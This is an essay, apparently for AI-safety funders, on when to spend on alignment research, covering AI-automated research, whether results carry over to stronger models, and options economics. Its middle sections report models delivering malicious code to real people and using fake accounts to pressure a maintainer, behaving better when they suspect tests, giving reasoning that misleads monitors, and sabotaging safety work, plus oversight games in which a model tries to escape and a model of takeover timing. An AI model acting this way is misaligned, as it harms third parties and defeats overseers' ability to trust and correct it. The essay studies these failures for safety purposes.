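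Cheaper mathematics could therefore lead funders to delay one kind of grant and make another sooner. Paying people to spend three years proving a known conjecture by hand now looks like poor value. But a grant to turn vague worries about supervision into precise conjectures looks better than it did a year ago, because AI can attempt the proofs as soon as the conjectures exist.

Ajeya Cotra drew a similar conclusion in an interview that 80,000 Hours recorded in October 2025, before either Anthropic study. She had led technical AI safety grants at the funder now called Coefficient Giving, and has since joined METR. She suggested that if AI turned out to be very good at mathematics, funders should perhaps shift their technical grants towards mathematical work, because the same money would achieve much more there.

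### Adding to AI research or multiplying it

The value of human research today depends on whether it will add to later AI research (the additive model) or multiply it (the multiplicative model). Suppose people have done 100 researcher-years of work on a problem, and AI will add 10,000 during crunch time. In the additive model, ten more researcher-years of human work now would raise the total by about 0.1%, so a funder might as well save the money. In the multiplicative model, if expertise grows in proportion to the work people have done, the same ten researcher-years would raise output by 10%, as much as another 1,000 researcher-years of AI work would.

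The August study offers some evidence for the additive view. Chen and colleagues compared 30 runs that started from a human researcher's idea with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well, which suggests that expert direction adds little on problems with a clear score.

But before the agents started, people had already identified the ten failures, built the benchmarks and published the methods that the agents went on to use. For sycophancy, 98% of the agents' proposals followed one published technique. When the researchers removed the survey of earlier research, the agents closed 21% of the sycophancy gap instead of 29%. Each of those figures comes from a single run, so the difference could be partly chance. If the effect is real, published research makes later AI research more productive even when its authors aren't supervising it.

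In the discussion under *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research*, one commenter doubts that a shortage of expert supervisors will hold AI research back for long. The commenter expects the limit to be whether companies can safely use their strongest models at all, and would therefore spend the time before crunch time on oversight methods, such as debate or monitoring a model's reasoning. Better oversight would help with every research problem, while expertise in one problem helps mainly with that one. One reply is that nobody can measure the chance of a catastrophe well enough to say that a given method makes a stronger model safe to use, and that learning to do so would take fundamental research.

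Another commenter finds language models useful only for questions the commenter can almost answer already, because wrong answers are then easy to spot. The commenter suggests that AI multiplies competence, and that some people's competence is negative. If so, cheaper AI would produce more bad results for people who can't recognise them, and a funder who saved money but had nobody able to judge the results well could do worse by spending more.

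### The part that AI cannot speed up

Even very fast AI researchers may not finish quickly. Suppose an alignment programme would take people ten years, that AI can't speed up 20% of the work, and that it does the rest 20 times faster. The programme then takes

10 × (0.2 + 0.8/20) = 2 + 0.4 = 2.4 years.

It finishes about four times faster, not 20 times. Infinitely fast AI would still leave two years.

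This limit also affects what to fund now. Suppose people can do two years of the programme before crunch time begins:

| What people do in advance | What remains | Time needed in crunch time |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 slow years and 8 that AI speeds up | 2.4 years |
| Two years of the work that AI speeds up | 2 slow years and 6 that AI speeds up | 2.3 years |
| The two slow years | 8 years that AI speeds up | 0.4 years |

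Two years of early work save either five weeks or two years, depending on which part of the work people do first. The argument that AI will make human research obsolete applies to the second row, while the third row describes a very strong reason to start early. However, people don't know exactly which work belongs in which row, and they can't do some of the slow work in advance, such as long tests of a system that doesn't exist yet.

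Some work is slow because its steps have to be done in order. Cotra expects some theoretical problems to need several insights, each depending on the one before. A hundred AI systems working in parallel might find the first insight sooner, but they would then have to look for the second, and might need three or four. Other work is slow because the experiments take a long time. The August agents could try hundreds of ideas because each training run took half an hour. Chen and colleagues expect harder failures to appear only when a model works on a task for days, so researchers may need many long runs to see them. They worry that alignment will therefore improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

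A commenter under the forum post lists three kinds of work to do before crunch time:

- Solve the problems that stand in the way of using AI researchers safely, especially oversight.
- Work on problems that AI will probably struggle to speed up, such as conceptual questions and policy.
- Spend a few years turning problems that are hard to automate into ones that AI can work on.

The last item would include building a reliable benchmark for a failure that lacks one, or stating a vague conjecture precisely. In the ten-year example, if some early work halved the share that AI can't speed up, from 20% to 10%, the programme would take 1.45 years of crunch time instead of 2.4.

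### Research that is hard to score or check

Both of Anthropic's studies used problems with a clear score, and the company chose the April problem for that reason. Anthropic says most alignment problems are much less tidy. Cotra expects AI to be best at tasks where success shows up quickly, because developers can train it on the result. Checking whether a program runs is quick, but it may take years to find out whether a research agenda was a good idea. A new or very rare failure has no benchmark, so agents like those in the August study would have no score to optimise.

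AI may be getting better at research judgement. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports an internal test of whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real projects. Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026. Anthropic also suggests that agents might make up for poor judgement by trying far more ideas than people could. If so, the scarce resource would be the ability to tell which results are sound.

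Checking can remove much of the agents' price advantage. If a person has to spend one hour checking every ten hours of an agent's work, the agent's work costs $40 and the checking costs $150, so each hour of AI research costs $19 instead of $4. Even if the agents became free, the cost would fall only to $15. By the simple break-even rule, a funder should therefore not wait for cheaper agents if the arrival risk is above 21%. Better agents would be a stronger reason to wait than cheaper ones, particularly if people could trust them enough to check less.

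People at AI companies already check very little of what their agents do. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's monitoring flags about 100,000 transcripts a week and that people review about 50 of them. Such a system may catch the worst incidents, but a funder could not use it to determine whether thousands of research findings were true.

In time, AI researchers could produce work that people cannot follow, which Anthropic calls "alien science". A misaligned system might also do alignment research badly on purpose. Cotra thinks such a system would have similar reasons to sabotage work on biological defences or on improving human decisions, so giving it that work instead would not avoid the problem. She is fairly optimistic that people can restrict and monitor early systems they do not fully trust and still get useful work from them. But checking everything slows the work down, and checking too little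 may give the system a chance to take over.

### A short crunch time

Cotra says it might take about 12 months to go from AI that automates AI research to superintelligence that nobody can control. The companies' plan to use AI for alignment research needs a period in which AI is already very useful but not yet too dangerous. She thinks that for the plan to work, people would have to notice this period coming, and it would have to last at least six months or a year. The programme in the example needs 2.4 years even with AI, so it would not fit in a 12-month period unless people did most of the slow part first or somebody slowed AI development.

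How much AI helps with later safety research also depends on which skills it acquires first. Cotra describes an unlucky case in which AI is excellent at making other AI systems learn faster but no good at safety research. People would then see the danger approaching without getting any help from the AI causing it. She thinks safety research that resembles ordinary machine learning is likely to benefit early, while moral philosophy and policy design may not.

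The safety tax is the extra effort developers need to make a system of a given power acceptably safe. AI could lower this tax by speeding up safety research before capabilities, so that developers have better methods by the time they need them. It could also raise the tax. If capabilities speed up first, developers will reach dangerous systems with less safety research done, and will have to put more effort into safety or accept more risk. This is quite plausible, because it is easier to write a good score for capability than for safety.

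The tax may be highest for systems that are mildly or moderately more capable than people. Weaker systems have fewer ways to cause a catastrophe, and by the time much stronger ones arrive, their predecessors may have worked out how to align them. If that is right, saved money would be most useful just before and during the period when mildly or moderately superhuman systems arrive. It could not replace alignment work on the first AI researchers, because their later contributions all depend on people being able to trust them.

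### Who will buy alignment research?

Cheap AI research helps only if someone uses it for alignment. Cotra thinks that if the companies' plan fails, the most likely reason is that they never move enough AI labour away from improving AI. A company with the equivalent of 100,000 excellent AI workers might assign only 100 to safety. According to 80,000 Hours' episode notes, no company had committed to a particular share when the interview was published.

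Anthropic has since estimated that safety took about 6% of the computing it used for AI research and development in one week of July, and that research led by AI took about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. Safety research often needs less computing than training a leading model, so its share of the company's effort may be larger than 6%. But if AI sped up all research equally and the shares stayed the same, alignment would not progress any faster relative to capabilities.

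An outside funder could pay for the missing research, which is the best argument for holding some money until crunch time. In October 2025, more than 80% of the grant money from Cotra's employer paid for salaries. She expected most of it might go to AI labour within a few years. But a company far ahead of its rivals might keep its best models to itself. Even if it sold access, the price could be very high, because the company could use the same chips to train its next model. Cotra suggests a funder could protect itself by owning shares in chip makers, which would gain value if computing became expensive, or even by owning chips and renting them out until they are needed. A funder with its own chips would still need an AI company's permission to run that company's latest models on them.

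Funders would also have to make decisions much faster. At Cotra's organisation, a junior member of staff usually found a grant and then convinced a manager, sometimes with as many as four layers of approval. She doubted that this process could handle a billion-dollar purchase of AI research. She wanted funders to keep testing whether AI can do their grantees' work, and to spend more on AI labour as it gets better at that work. She was sure that funders should act before crunch time, and she wanted people to start early on work that takes a long time to set up and that AI may not be able to speed up, such as building physical defences against pandemics or public support for a treaty.

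## Does alignment work carry over to stronger models?

Whether people or AI systems do the research, a result from this year's models will help with later ones only if it still holds for them. If a result keeps a fraction c of its value with each new generation, cⁿ remains after n generations. A carry-over of 0.8 leaves 41% after four generations, and one of 0.5 leaves 6%. A break in the paradigm, such as a switch to a different kind of network, could remove the rest at once. If each generation has a one in ten chance of bringing such a break, the expected value after four generations with a carry-over of 0.8 falls from 41% to 27%.

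Low carry-over is a reason to wait. If a funder cares about only one future system, research done one generation later is worth 1/c times as much to that system, where c is the carry-over, because it goes through one fewer transition. By the simple break-even rule, the funder should then wait for the next generation only if the chance that the system arrives first is below 1 − c, which is 20% for a carry-over of 0.8 and 50% for 0.5. The case for starting now is stronger if the research also protects every generation along the way. If each generation matters equally, the research's total value is 1/(1 − c) times its value to the first, or five times at 0.8 and twice at 0.5.

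A funder should count generations by changes in how companies build models rather than by version numbers. Between March and November 2026, Anthropic's Opus line went from version 4.6 to 5.5, with three versions in between. If every step had reduced the value of earlier results by a fifth, less than half of that value would have remained after eight months. That estimate seems too pessimistic for small updates and could be too optimistic for a new training method.

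### What can survive a new model

Alignment research produces several things, and they wear out at different speeds.

| Product | Why it might last | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| A model's trained behaviour | The developer repeats the training on the next model | The model's retirement |
| A training or supervision method | It depends on few details of the model | A new way of training, or a model that can fool its judges |
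| A test or monitor | Developers can run it on each release | Models that recognise the test or hide their reasoning |
| An understanding of why failures happen | Later systems fail for the same reasons | A system that fails for new reasons |
| Skilled people | They can learn new methods | They leave, or the work changes faster than they can learn |

Most grants produce more than one kind of output. Suppose half of a grant's value is a specific finding with a carry-over of 0.5 per generation, and the other half is the skill of the people who made it, with a carry-over of 0.9. After four generations the grant keeps about 36% of its value, and skill accounts for about nine tenths of what remains. A funder who cares about systems several generations away should therefore look mainly at a project's most durable output, even if it is a small part of what the project delivers this year.

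Parts of the same interpretability project can carry over to new models at very different rates. Interpretability tools read a network's internal activity, and a deception detector might look for a particular pattern in one network. A new network will probably represent deception with a different pattern, so researchers have to find it again, although they can use the same procedure. Sometimes they can translate their earlier work instead. In *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models* (2025), Oozeer and colleagues learned a mapping between the internal activity of two models and used it to transfer interventions that removed hidden triggers or made models refuse harmful requests. But the models were fairly small and similar in design, so the result is only weak evidence about whether this would work for a much stronger system.

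The ideas behind alignment methods can remain useful after a change of paradigm, even when the original programs do not. Some methods for making AI agents cautious were first developed for very simple learners, which store a value for each situation in a table. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) combines these methods with a statistical technique to produce a safeguard with formal guarantees for agents based on language models.

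### Training from human preferences

One of the longest records of an alignment method moving between generations belongs to training from human preferences. Christiano, Leike and colleagues introduced its modern form in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), a joint project of OpenAI and DeepMind. They wanted to teach simulated robots things that are easy to recognise but hard to specify, such as a backflip. A person watched pairs of clips a second or two long and picked the better one in each pair. A separate network, the reward model, learned to give each clip a score R that predicted these choices:

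P(the person prefers A to B) = e^R(A) / [e^R(A) + e^R(B)]

The robot then practised to raise its score. It learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour to make. The project also produced an early example of a fooled judge. A simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object instead moved between the object and the camera, so it only appeared to be grasping the object.

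In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI applied the same scoring rule to GPT-2, a language model. They had to start from a network already trained on text, because no model could learn English from a few thousand comparisons. They also had to penalise the model for drifting too far from that network, since it could otherwise produce strange text that the reward model scored highly. The method took three more years to reach a product. In 2022, people preferred the answers of OpenAI's 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

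Developers then began to replace the human judges. Later in 2022, Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* used a model to compare answers against a list of written principles, and kept human comparisons only for helpfulness. In 2023, researchers at Stanford showed that developers could train directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. For mathematics and programming, companies now often use a computer to check a model's answers and reward the correct ones.

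The robots, networks and learning algorithm from the 2017 preference-training project are no longer in use, and neither is the assumption that a person makes every comparison. People still use the scoring rule and the idea of learning what people want from their choices. This is very good carry-over for nine years, but preference training has been unusually successful. The average for alignment research must be lower, because it includes the research lines that people abandoned.

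Preference training also still depends on its judges when the models are stronger. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026) reports that AI systems are improving faster at making their work seem good than at making it good, especially where the work is hard to check. *Confirmation bias* (2025) recounts that Leike and colleagues, anticipating this problem, proposed recursive reward modelling in 2018. In this approach, models trained to predict human preferences give feedback to other models, and each generation of judges helps to train a more capable one. Whether preference training can still work for superintelligence depends largely on whether the judges stay reliable from one generation to the next.

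### Supervision across a widening gap

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how supervision changes with the gap between the supervisor and the system it supervises. Language models of different strengths played four games. In each, a "Guard" tried to supervise and a "Houdini" tried to get past it:

- In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a secret killer among them by talking and voting.
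- In Debate, a judge decides between two models after three rounds of argument.
- In Backdoor Code, one model hides a flaw in a working program and another inspects the program.
- In Wargames, a model plays an AI trying to escape from a company over five simulated months, while another tries to stop it and a third decides what happens.

The researchers used the results to give each model two Elo ratings, the measure that chess players use, with one rating for each role. If the Guard has rating E_G and the Houdini has rating E_H, the Guard's chance of winning is

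p = 1 / [1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)].

They then compared these ratings with each model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. A 400-point gap in general rating means people prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times in eleven.

The results differed by game. In Debate, more capable judges did better but more capable debaters did not, which is what a supervisor would hope for. In Backdoor Code, extra capability helped the model hiding the flaw more than the model looking for it, mostly because stronger models more often produced a working program rather than because they hid their flaws better.

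Engels and colleagues estimate that with a 400-point gap in general ability, supervision would succeed 51.7% of the time in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. The Debate figure amounts to almost no supervision, because a judge who guesses at random is right half the time. The estimates assume that ability in these games has no ceiling. If it did, supervision could be much more durable, because no amount of intelligence lets a player beat a perfect opponent at a game like noughts and crosses.

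#### The value of models in between

The same paper works out what happens if a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then supervises the next. Every step has to succeed. Suppose the strongest model is 800 points ahead of the first supervisor in general ability, but supervision is so much easier than evasion that the two are evenly matched in the game. If ability in both roles rises in step with general ability, the chances are:

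| Models in between | Chance that each step succeeds | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 91% | 83% |
| 3 | 97% | 88% |

Adding more than about four intermediate models makes the result worse, because each extra step can also fail. If the model trying to escape has the advantage in the game, a single step appears to be best.

Gradual progress helps a lot if supervision is easier than evasion, but little otherwise. Even then, it helps only if developers align each model before relying on it to supervise the next. The risk of failure also accumulates over generations. If every generation needs a new round of supervision and each round has a 10% chance of failing, the chance of getting through seven generations without a failure is 48%.

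These numbers come from models well over a year old, which deceived their supervisors only because the researchers told them to. Engels and colleagues also note that errors in a real chain of supervisors might depend on each other, which could make the chain more or less reliable than the product implies. Repeating the games with 2026 models would be fairly cheap and would show whether the measured slopes carry over.

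### The same test on successive models

In July 2026, UK AISI gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise with internet access. The model was supposed to attack only a simulated network. In the worst case described in UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code. The model did no real harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs.

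In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) built 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises to find out whether other models would do the same. Each gave the model a permitted target and a record of failed attempts to reach it. They then measured how often each of eight models tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the exercise.

| Developer | Model | Runs with an attempted delivery |
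|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |

OpenAI's results show how a good score can fail to carry over. GPT-5.5 never attempted a delivery, but its written reasoning suggests that practical obstacles, such as being unable to open an account, usually stopped it. Attacks became more common from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra, and from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5. The researchers think this may be partly because more capable models could get past more of these obstacles. Opus 4.8 also often ran out of room to continue, so its true rate could be higher. A funder who took GPT-5.5's score of zero as evidence that OpenAI's alignment methods worked would have expected its successors to behave much better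 than they did.

#### Why the improvement is hard to read

The newer Claude models attacked far less than Mythos 5, and when they held back, they mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the exercise. But they also suspected much more often that somebody was testing their alignment, a possibility Mythos 5 raised in only 2% of runs.

A model may attack less often in alignment tests because it is better aligned, or only because it suspects more often that it is being tested. Suppose a model attacks in 61% of runs when it does not suspect a test, and never attacks when it does. If it suspects a test in 2% of runs, it will attack in about 60% of all runs. If a later version suspects a test in 98% of runs, it will attack in only about 1% of all runs, even though it is just as dangerous outside a test. Researchers could look only at the runs in which a model's reasoning contains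 no suspicion, but a model may recognise a test without writing this down.

Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that they cannot confidently attribute the improvement to alignment. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether training or awareness of the test explains it, though both could be partly right. Similarly, Cotra's *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) says that outsiders can't easily tell whether training has simply taught a model to do well on the alignment benchmarks that companies publish.

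GPT-6 Astra's score could be wrong in the opposite direction. In 89% of runs, its output correctly described its tool results as fabricated. It might attack less if the targets seemed real.

#### From answering questions to doing tasks

The institute's researchers also replayed the July incident in a simulator. When a model works on a long task, it periodically summarises its progress and continues from the summary. The researchers edited the summary that Mythos 5 had written just before the attack, inserting as many as 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the situation.

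With about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and outside the exercise, but it still attacked in every run the researchers observed with all 16 edits. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Of the other six models in this experiment, all except Opus 5.5 also frequently attacked in situations where they said, if asked, that attacking would hurt real people.

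One possible explanation is that alignment training works better for answering questions than for long, difficult tasks. The institute could not test this because it lacked details of the training. If this explanation is right, alignment can fail to carry over from one activity to another within a single model, and results from conversations are a poor guide to future systems that will mostly do long tasks.

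#### Tests and monitors wear out

Järviniemi and colleagues excluded GPT-6 Astra from the replay experiment because it suspected a simulation too often for them to trust the results. Their method had worked on seven other models but was unusable on this one, which OpenAI had released within two months of the original incident.

A model's reasoning can also mislead a monitor. Mythos 5 often justified its attack by asserting, for poor reasons, that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it concluded that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but a person who uses such an assistant would have the same file. All the clearly invalid arguments that the researchers found supported the conclusion that allowed the attack to continue. Anthropic's own monitor would probably have missed a similar incident at the company because the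 model's reasoning made its actions look acceptable. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) warns that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

Some tests have lasted longer. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* describes tests of Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Opus 4.5, and the institute has since tested later models for sabotage of safety research. Neither Opus 4.7 nor Mythos Preview started any sabotage unprompted, and both refused to help with safety work less often than earlier models did. But Mythos Preview continued with sabotage about twice as often as Opus 4.6, and UK AISI could not rule out that the models were behaving well because they recognised the tests. A test suite needs constant maintenance, so a funder should pay for the upkeep as well as the first version.

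### Will the change be gradual or sharp?

All of this evidence comes from systems that could not have overpowered their developers. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that the important transition comes when a system could do so if it tried. Before then, people can study a failure and fix it, but afterwards a serious failure could kill everybody, so alignment methods have to work the first time, in conditions where nobody has been able to test them. They compare this to a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't reach after launch.

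Good behaviour before the transition could be misleading, because a system that would lose a fight with its developers has a reason to cooperate whatever its goals are. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast, Yudkowsky, Soares and colleagues, 2025) argues that we should expect human extinction if superintelligence is built with anything like current methods. It also argues that AI may spend very little time near human level. In Go, for example, AI went within about a year from never having won a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best.

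Go is one example of a fast rise in ability, but chess programs took about 30 years to get from amateur tournaments to beating the world champion. A fast rise does not show that alignment methods will stop working, although it would leave less time to notice if they did.

Google DeepMind expects more warning. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Shah, Irpan and colleagues assume "approximate continuity", meaning that general capabilities will not make large jumps relative to the computing and research effort that go into them. If this is right, a flaw in a safety method should first appear in a system only slightly more capable than current ones, and researchers can revise the method before they need it for a much stronger system. But the assumption doesn't limit how fast capabilities grow over time. If AI starts to do most AI research, effort could grow so fast that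 researchers have only a few months to make revisions, even if progress is continuous.

Capabilities can also grow smoothly while behaviour changes suddenly. Suppose an AI system would gain 1 from a successful takeover and lose 4 from a failed one. It should try only if its chance of success is above 80%. As that chance rises from 10% to 79%, its developers see perfect cooperation, and at 81% it attempts a takeover. DeepMind's argument therefore needs some of the failures to show up early, as well as continuity in capabilities.

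Real systems would probably be less precise than this. Companies run many copies of a model, and if the copies misjudge their chances, some will try too early. The models of 2026 have not waited until they could win. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) lists AI agents that broke loose inside OpenAI in May and others that hacked companies in July. These incidents gave developers a chance to learn before a catastrophe, as the gradual view predicts. But they seem to have come from models trying too hard to finish a task, so they are weak evidence about whether a model that was deliberately waiting for an opportunity would also reveal itself early.

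Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that most current models are pretty well aligned but that he was still very worried about future ones.

#### Is the risk low because of alignment or lack of ability?

METR's reviews of Anthropic's safety claims help show how far current evidence applies to later models. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's argument that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low, and that this conclusion would also apply to future models within stated limits. In March 2026, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, partly because the model had been in use for weeks without a major incident. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on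 the company's assessment, notes that by August Anthropic had raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low".

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) explicitly relies on carry-over. One of its arguments is that experience with earlier models makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely in the newer ones. It also lists as a limitation that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

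METR published its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) in October. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment had indeed been low in July, but they thought so mainly because the models were not capable enough, rather than because of alignment training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's own report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions.

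The reason for a low risk matters more to a funder than the rating. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is the chance that a model is badly misaligned, multiplied by the chance that such a model could succeed:

| Main reason the risk is low | Chance of misalignment | Chance of success if misaligned | Risk now | Risk if success becomes certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited ability | 20% | 2% | 0.4% | 20% |
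| Good alignment | 2% | 20% | 0.4% | 2% |

The risk today is the same in both rows, but it could grow fiftyfold in the first and only fivefold in the second. METR's judgement suggests the first row is closer to reality. If so, the present safety record will lose much of its value as models improve, even if alignment gets no harder.

A funder can't expect more results from weaker models to settle the dispute over continuity, because a long run of good behaviour before the transition is consistent with both Yudkowsky and Soares's view and DeepMind's. The funder therefore has to decide now how much weight to give each view. The more likely a sharp change seems, the less weight good test scores on current models should get, and the more the funder should value work that does not depend on those scores, such as finding out why supervision fails.

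## Which commitments are hard to reverse?

Funders will make some mistakes, and some are much harder to correct than others. Money spent on research can't be recovered if the research turns out to be useless, which is a reason to wait. But a catastrophe is also permanent, and research that could have prevented it is worth little afterwards, so there is also a reason to start early. Economists who study pollution have worked on the same conflict since the 1970s.

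### Sunk costs and sunk benefits

Spending is sunk if it buys something of little use to anyone else. Pindyck gives the example of a steel plant, which can only make steel, and notes that hiring and training workers is partly irreversible too. An alignment funder can rent out or resell computer chips, but can't recover the money spent training a theorist for two years in a method that doesn't work.

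Preventing permanent damage has what Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, calls a sunk benefit. In his example, a government can end a source of pollution at a sunk cost of $2 billion. Each ton of pollution does $20 of damage a year. In ten years the government will learn whether the figure is $10 or $30 from then on, with equal chances. At today's figure, ending the pollution is worth $2.5 billion, so the NPV rule says to act. But the government should wait if acting early costs more than it gains:

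Cost of acting early = K × (1 − ½e^(−rT))

Benefit of acting early = D × (1 − e^(−rT)) + ½ × D_low × e^(−rT)

K is the sunk cost, r is the interest rate (4%) and T is the ten-year delay. D is the present value of the damage from polluting forever at today's figure, and D_low is the present value at the low figure. A government that acts early pays K now. If it waited ten years, it would have an even chance of paying K then or never paying it. Acting early avoids ten years of damage, plus the later damage that the government would have tolerated after good news.

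| Assumptions | Cost of acting early | Benefit of acting early | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% of the pollution clears each year | $1.33 billion | $1.24 billion | Wait |
| Only 1% clears each year | $1.33 billion | $1.49 billion | Act |
| 2% clears, and later damage is $0 or $40 | $1.33 billion | $0.82 billion | Wait |
| 2% clears, and the government can recover 90% of the cost | $0.73 billion | $0.82 billion | Act |

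More permanent damage strengthens the case for acting now, but waiting can still be better. If the damage might turn out to be zero, the government should wait even when only 1% of the pollution clears each year, because it could waste the whole $2 billion. Being able to recover the cost also favours acting now. With the original damage figures, the government should act at once if it could get back more than about 75% of its money.

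*Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck, 1998) includes a version of its model in which the government can act against pollution at any time. In that version, the government should wait until the damage reaches $32 a ton, twice the level at which ordinary cost-benefit analysis would recommend action. Greater uncertainty always means more delay, because acting commits the government to the full cost, while waiting another month adds only a month of pollution. Pindyck warns that assuming all the costs are sunk may be extreme.

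He also describes a model by Charles Kolstad in which cutting pollution has no sunk cost but pollution is permanent. In this model, a government that expects to learn faster should pollute less now. Expecting to know more later is therefore a reason to wait only if acting is harder to undo than waiting.

#### When the harm comes all at once

A single deployment of an unsafe AI system could do permanent harm, whereas pollution builds up gradually. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but not one whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained network) it has published. It may also be unable to stop a system that has copied itself elsewhere.

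Suppose a research programme costs C, and there is an even chance that the problem it addresses is real. If it is real, the programme would prevent harm worth V, counting only harm that nobody could repair later. In a year the funder will know whether the problem is real. But there is a chance h that somebody deploys the dangerous system first, and only research that starts now would be ready for it. If the funder starts now and the problem turns out not to be real, it can recover a share s of the cost. Ignoring interest, waiting is better only if

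V < C × (1 + h − s)/h.

| Chance of deployment within the year (h) | Wait if V is below this, with nothing recoverable | Wait if V is below this, with half recoverable |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 101 × cost | 51 × cost |
| 10% | 11 × cost | 6 × cost |
| 30% | 4.3 × cost | 2.7 × cost |

The sunk cost matters more when deployment is unlikely and the harm is modest or repairable. The permanent harm matters more when V is hundreds of times the cost, as it could easily be if a small grant reduced the chance of extinction even slightly. But V includes only the harm that this programme would prevent, so a catastrophe that the research could not affect is no reason to fund it, even if the catastrophe would be permanent.

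Pindyck discusses a model by Urvashi Narain and Anthony Fisher in which pollution makes a permanent catastrophe more likely. He concludes that not knowing when the catastrophe will come only raises the effective discount rate. The argument for early research therefore depends on how much the research reduces the risk.

### When should a programme continue?

A funder may be right to continue a programme under conditions that would not justify starting it. Economists call this hysteresis, meaning an effect that outlasts its cause. For example, foreign companies that entered the United States market because the dollar was strong kept up their sales there long after it weakened.

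Dixit (1992), in *Investment and Hysteresis*, observes that firms wait to invest until prices are well above their average costs, then put up with long periods of losses before they leave. Staying can be as rational as waiting, because a firm that stays might avoid paying to enter again when prices recover.

The same reasoning gives two thresholds for a research programme. Suppose a programme costs 4 to set up, 1 a year to run and nothing to close. Its yearly output is worth P, which changes by random percentages with a volatility of 10%, and interest is 2.5%. A running programme is worth more than an idle one by

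G(P) = (P − 1)/0.025 + B × P^(−1.79) − A × P^(2.79).

The first term is the value of running the programme forever. The second is the value of the option to close it. The third is the value of the option to start, which the funder has already used once the programme is running. The funder should start when G reaches 4, the set-up cost, and close when G falls to zero. As with the threshold V*, the slopes must match too, so the slope of G is zero at both points. These four conditions determine A, B and both thresholds.

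| Situation | Start if P is above | Close if P is below |
|---|---|---|
| P never changes | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| P has a volatility of 10% | 1.47 | 0.77 |
| There is also a 20% chance each year that the programme becomes useless | 2.30 | 0.87 |

With 10% volatility and P at 0.9, a funder who already has the programme should keep it, but a funder with the same information who doesn't have it should not start it. The risk that the programme becomes useless widens the range of P over which this is true, mainly because a new programme has less time to repay its set-up cost.

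#### The sunk-cost fallacy

Continuing a project because of the money already spent on it is a mistake, known as the sunk-cost fallacy. Suppose a team has spent 10 and needs another 3 to finish a result. If the result is worth 4, the funder should pay the 3, although it would be foolish to pay a new team 13 for the same result. If the result is worth only 2, the funder should stop, regardless of the 10 already spent.

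The 10 already spent may have left the team with useful skills, working software, or data that another group would need a year to collect. A funder can judge the value of these separately from the money spent by imagining that it has just inherited the team for free. If it would then pay for the team's next year, it has a reason to continue.

Managers can also use hysteresis as an excuse to keep a weak programme open. Nobody can measure P for alignment research, so a manager can always say that P is above the closing threshold and the programme will recover. A funder should therefore ask what has to be true for the programme to recover, and when anybody will know whether it is true.

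#### Is it easier to stop or to start?

One argument for keeping a doubtful research programme alive as an option is that restarting it is expensive once the skilled people have left. The same programme can also be hard to stop, because the researchers it pays have good reasons to object.

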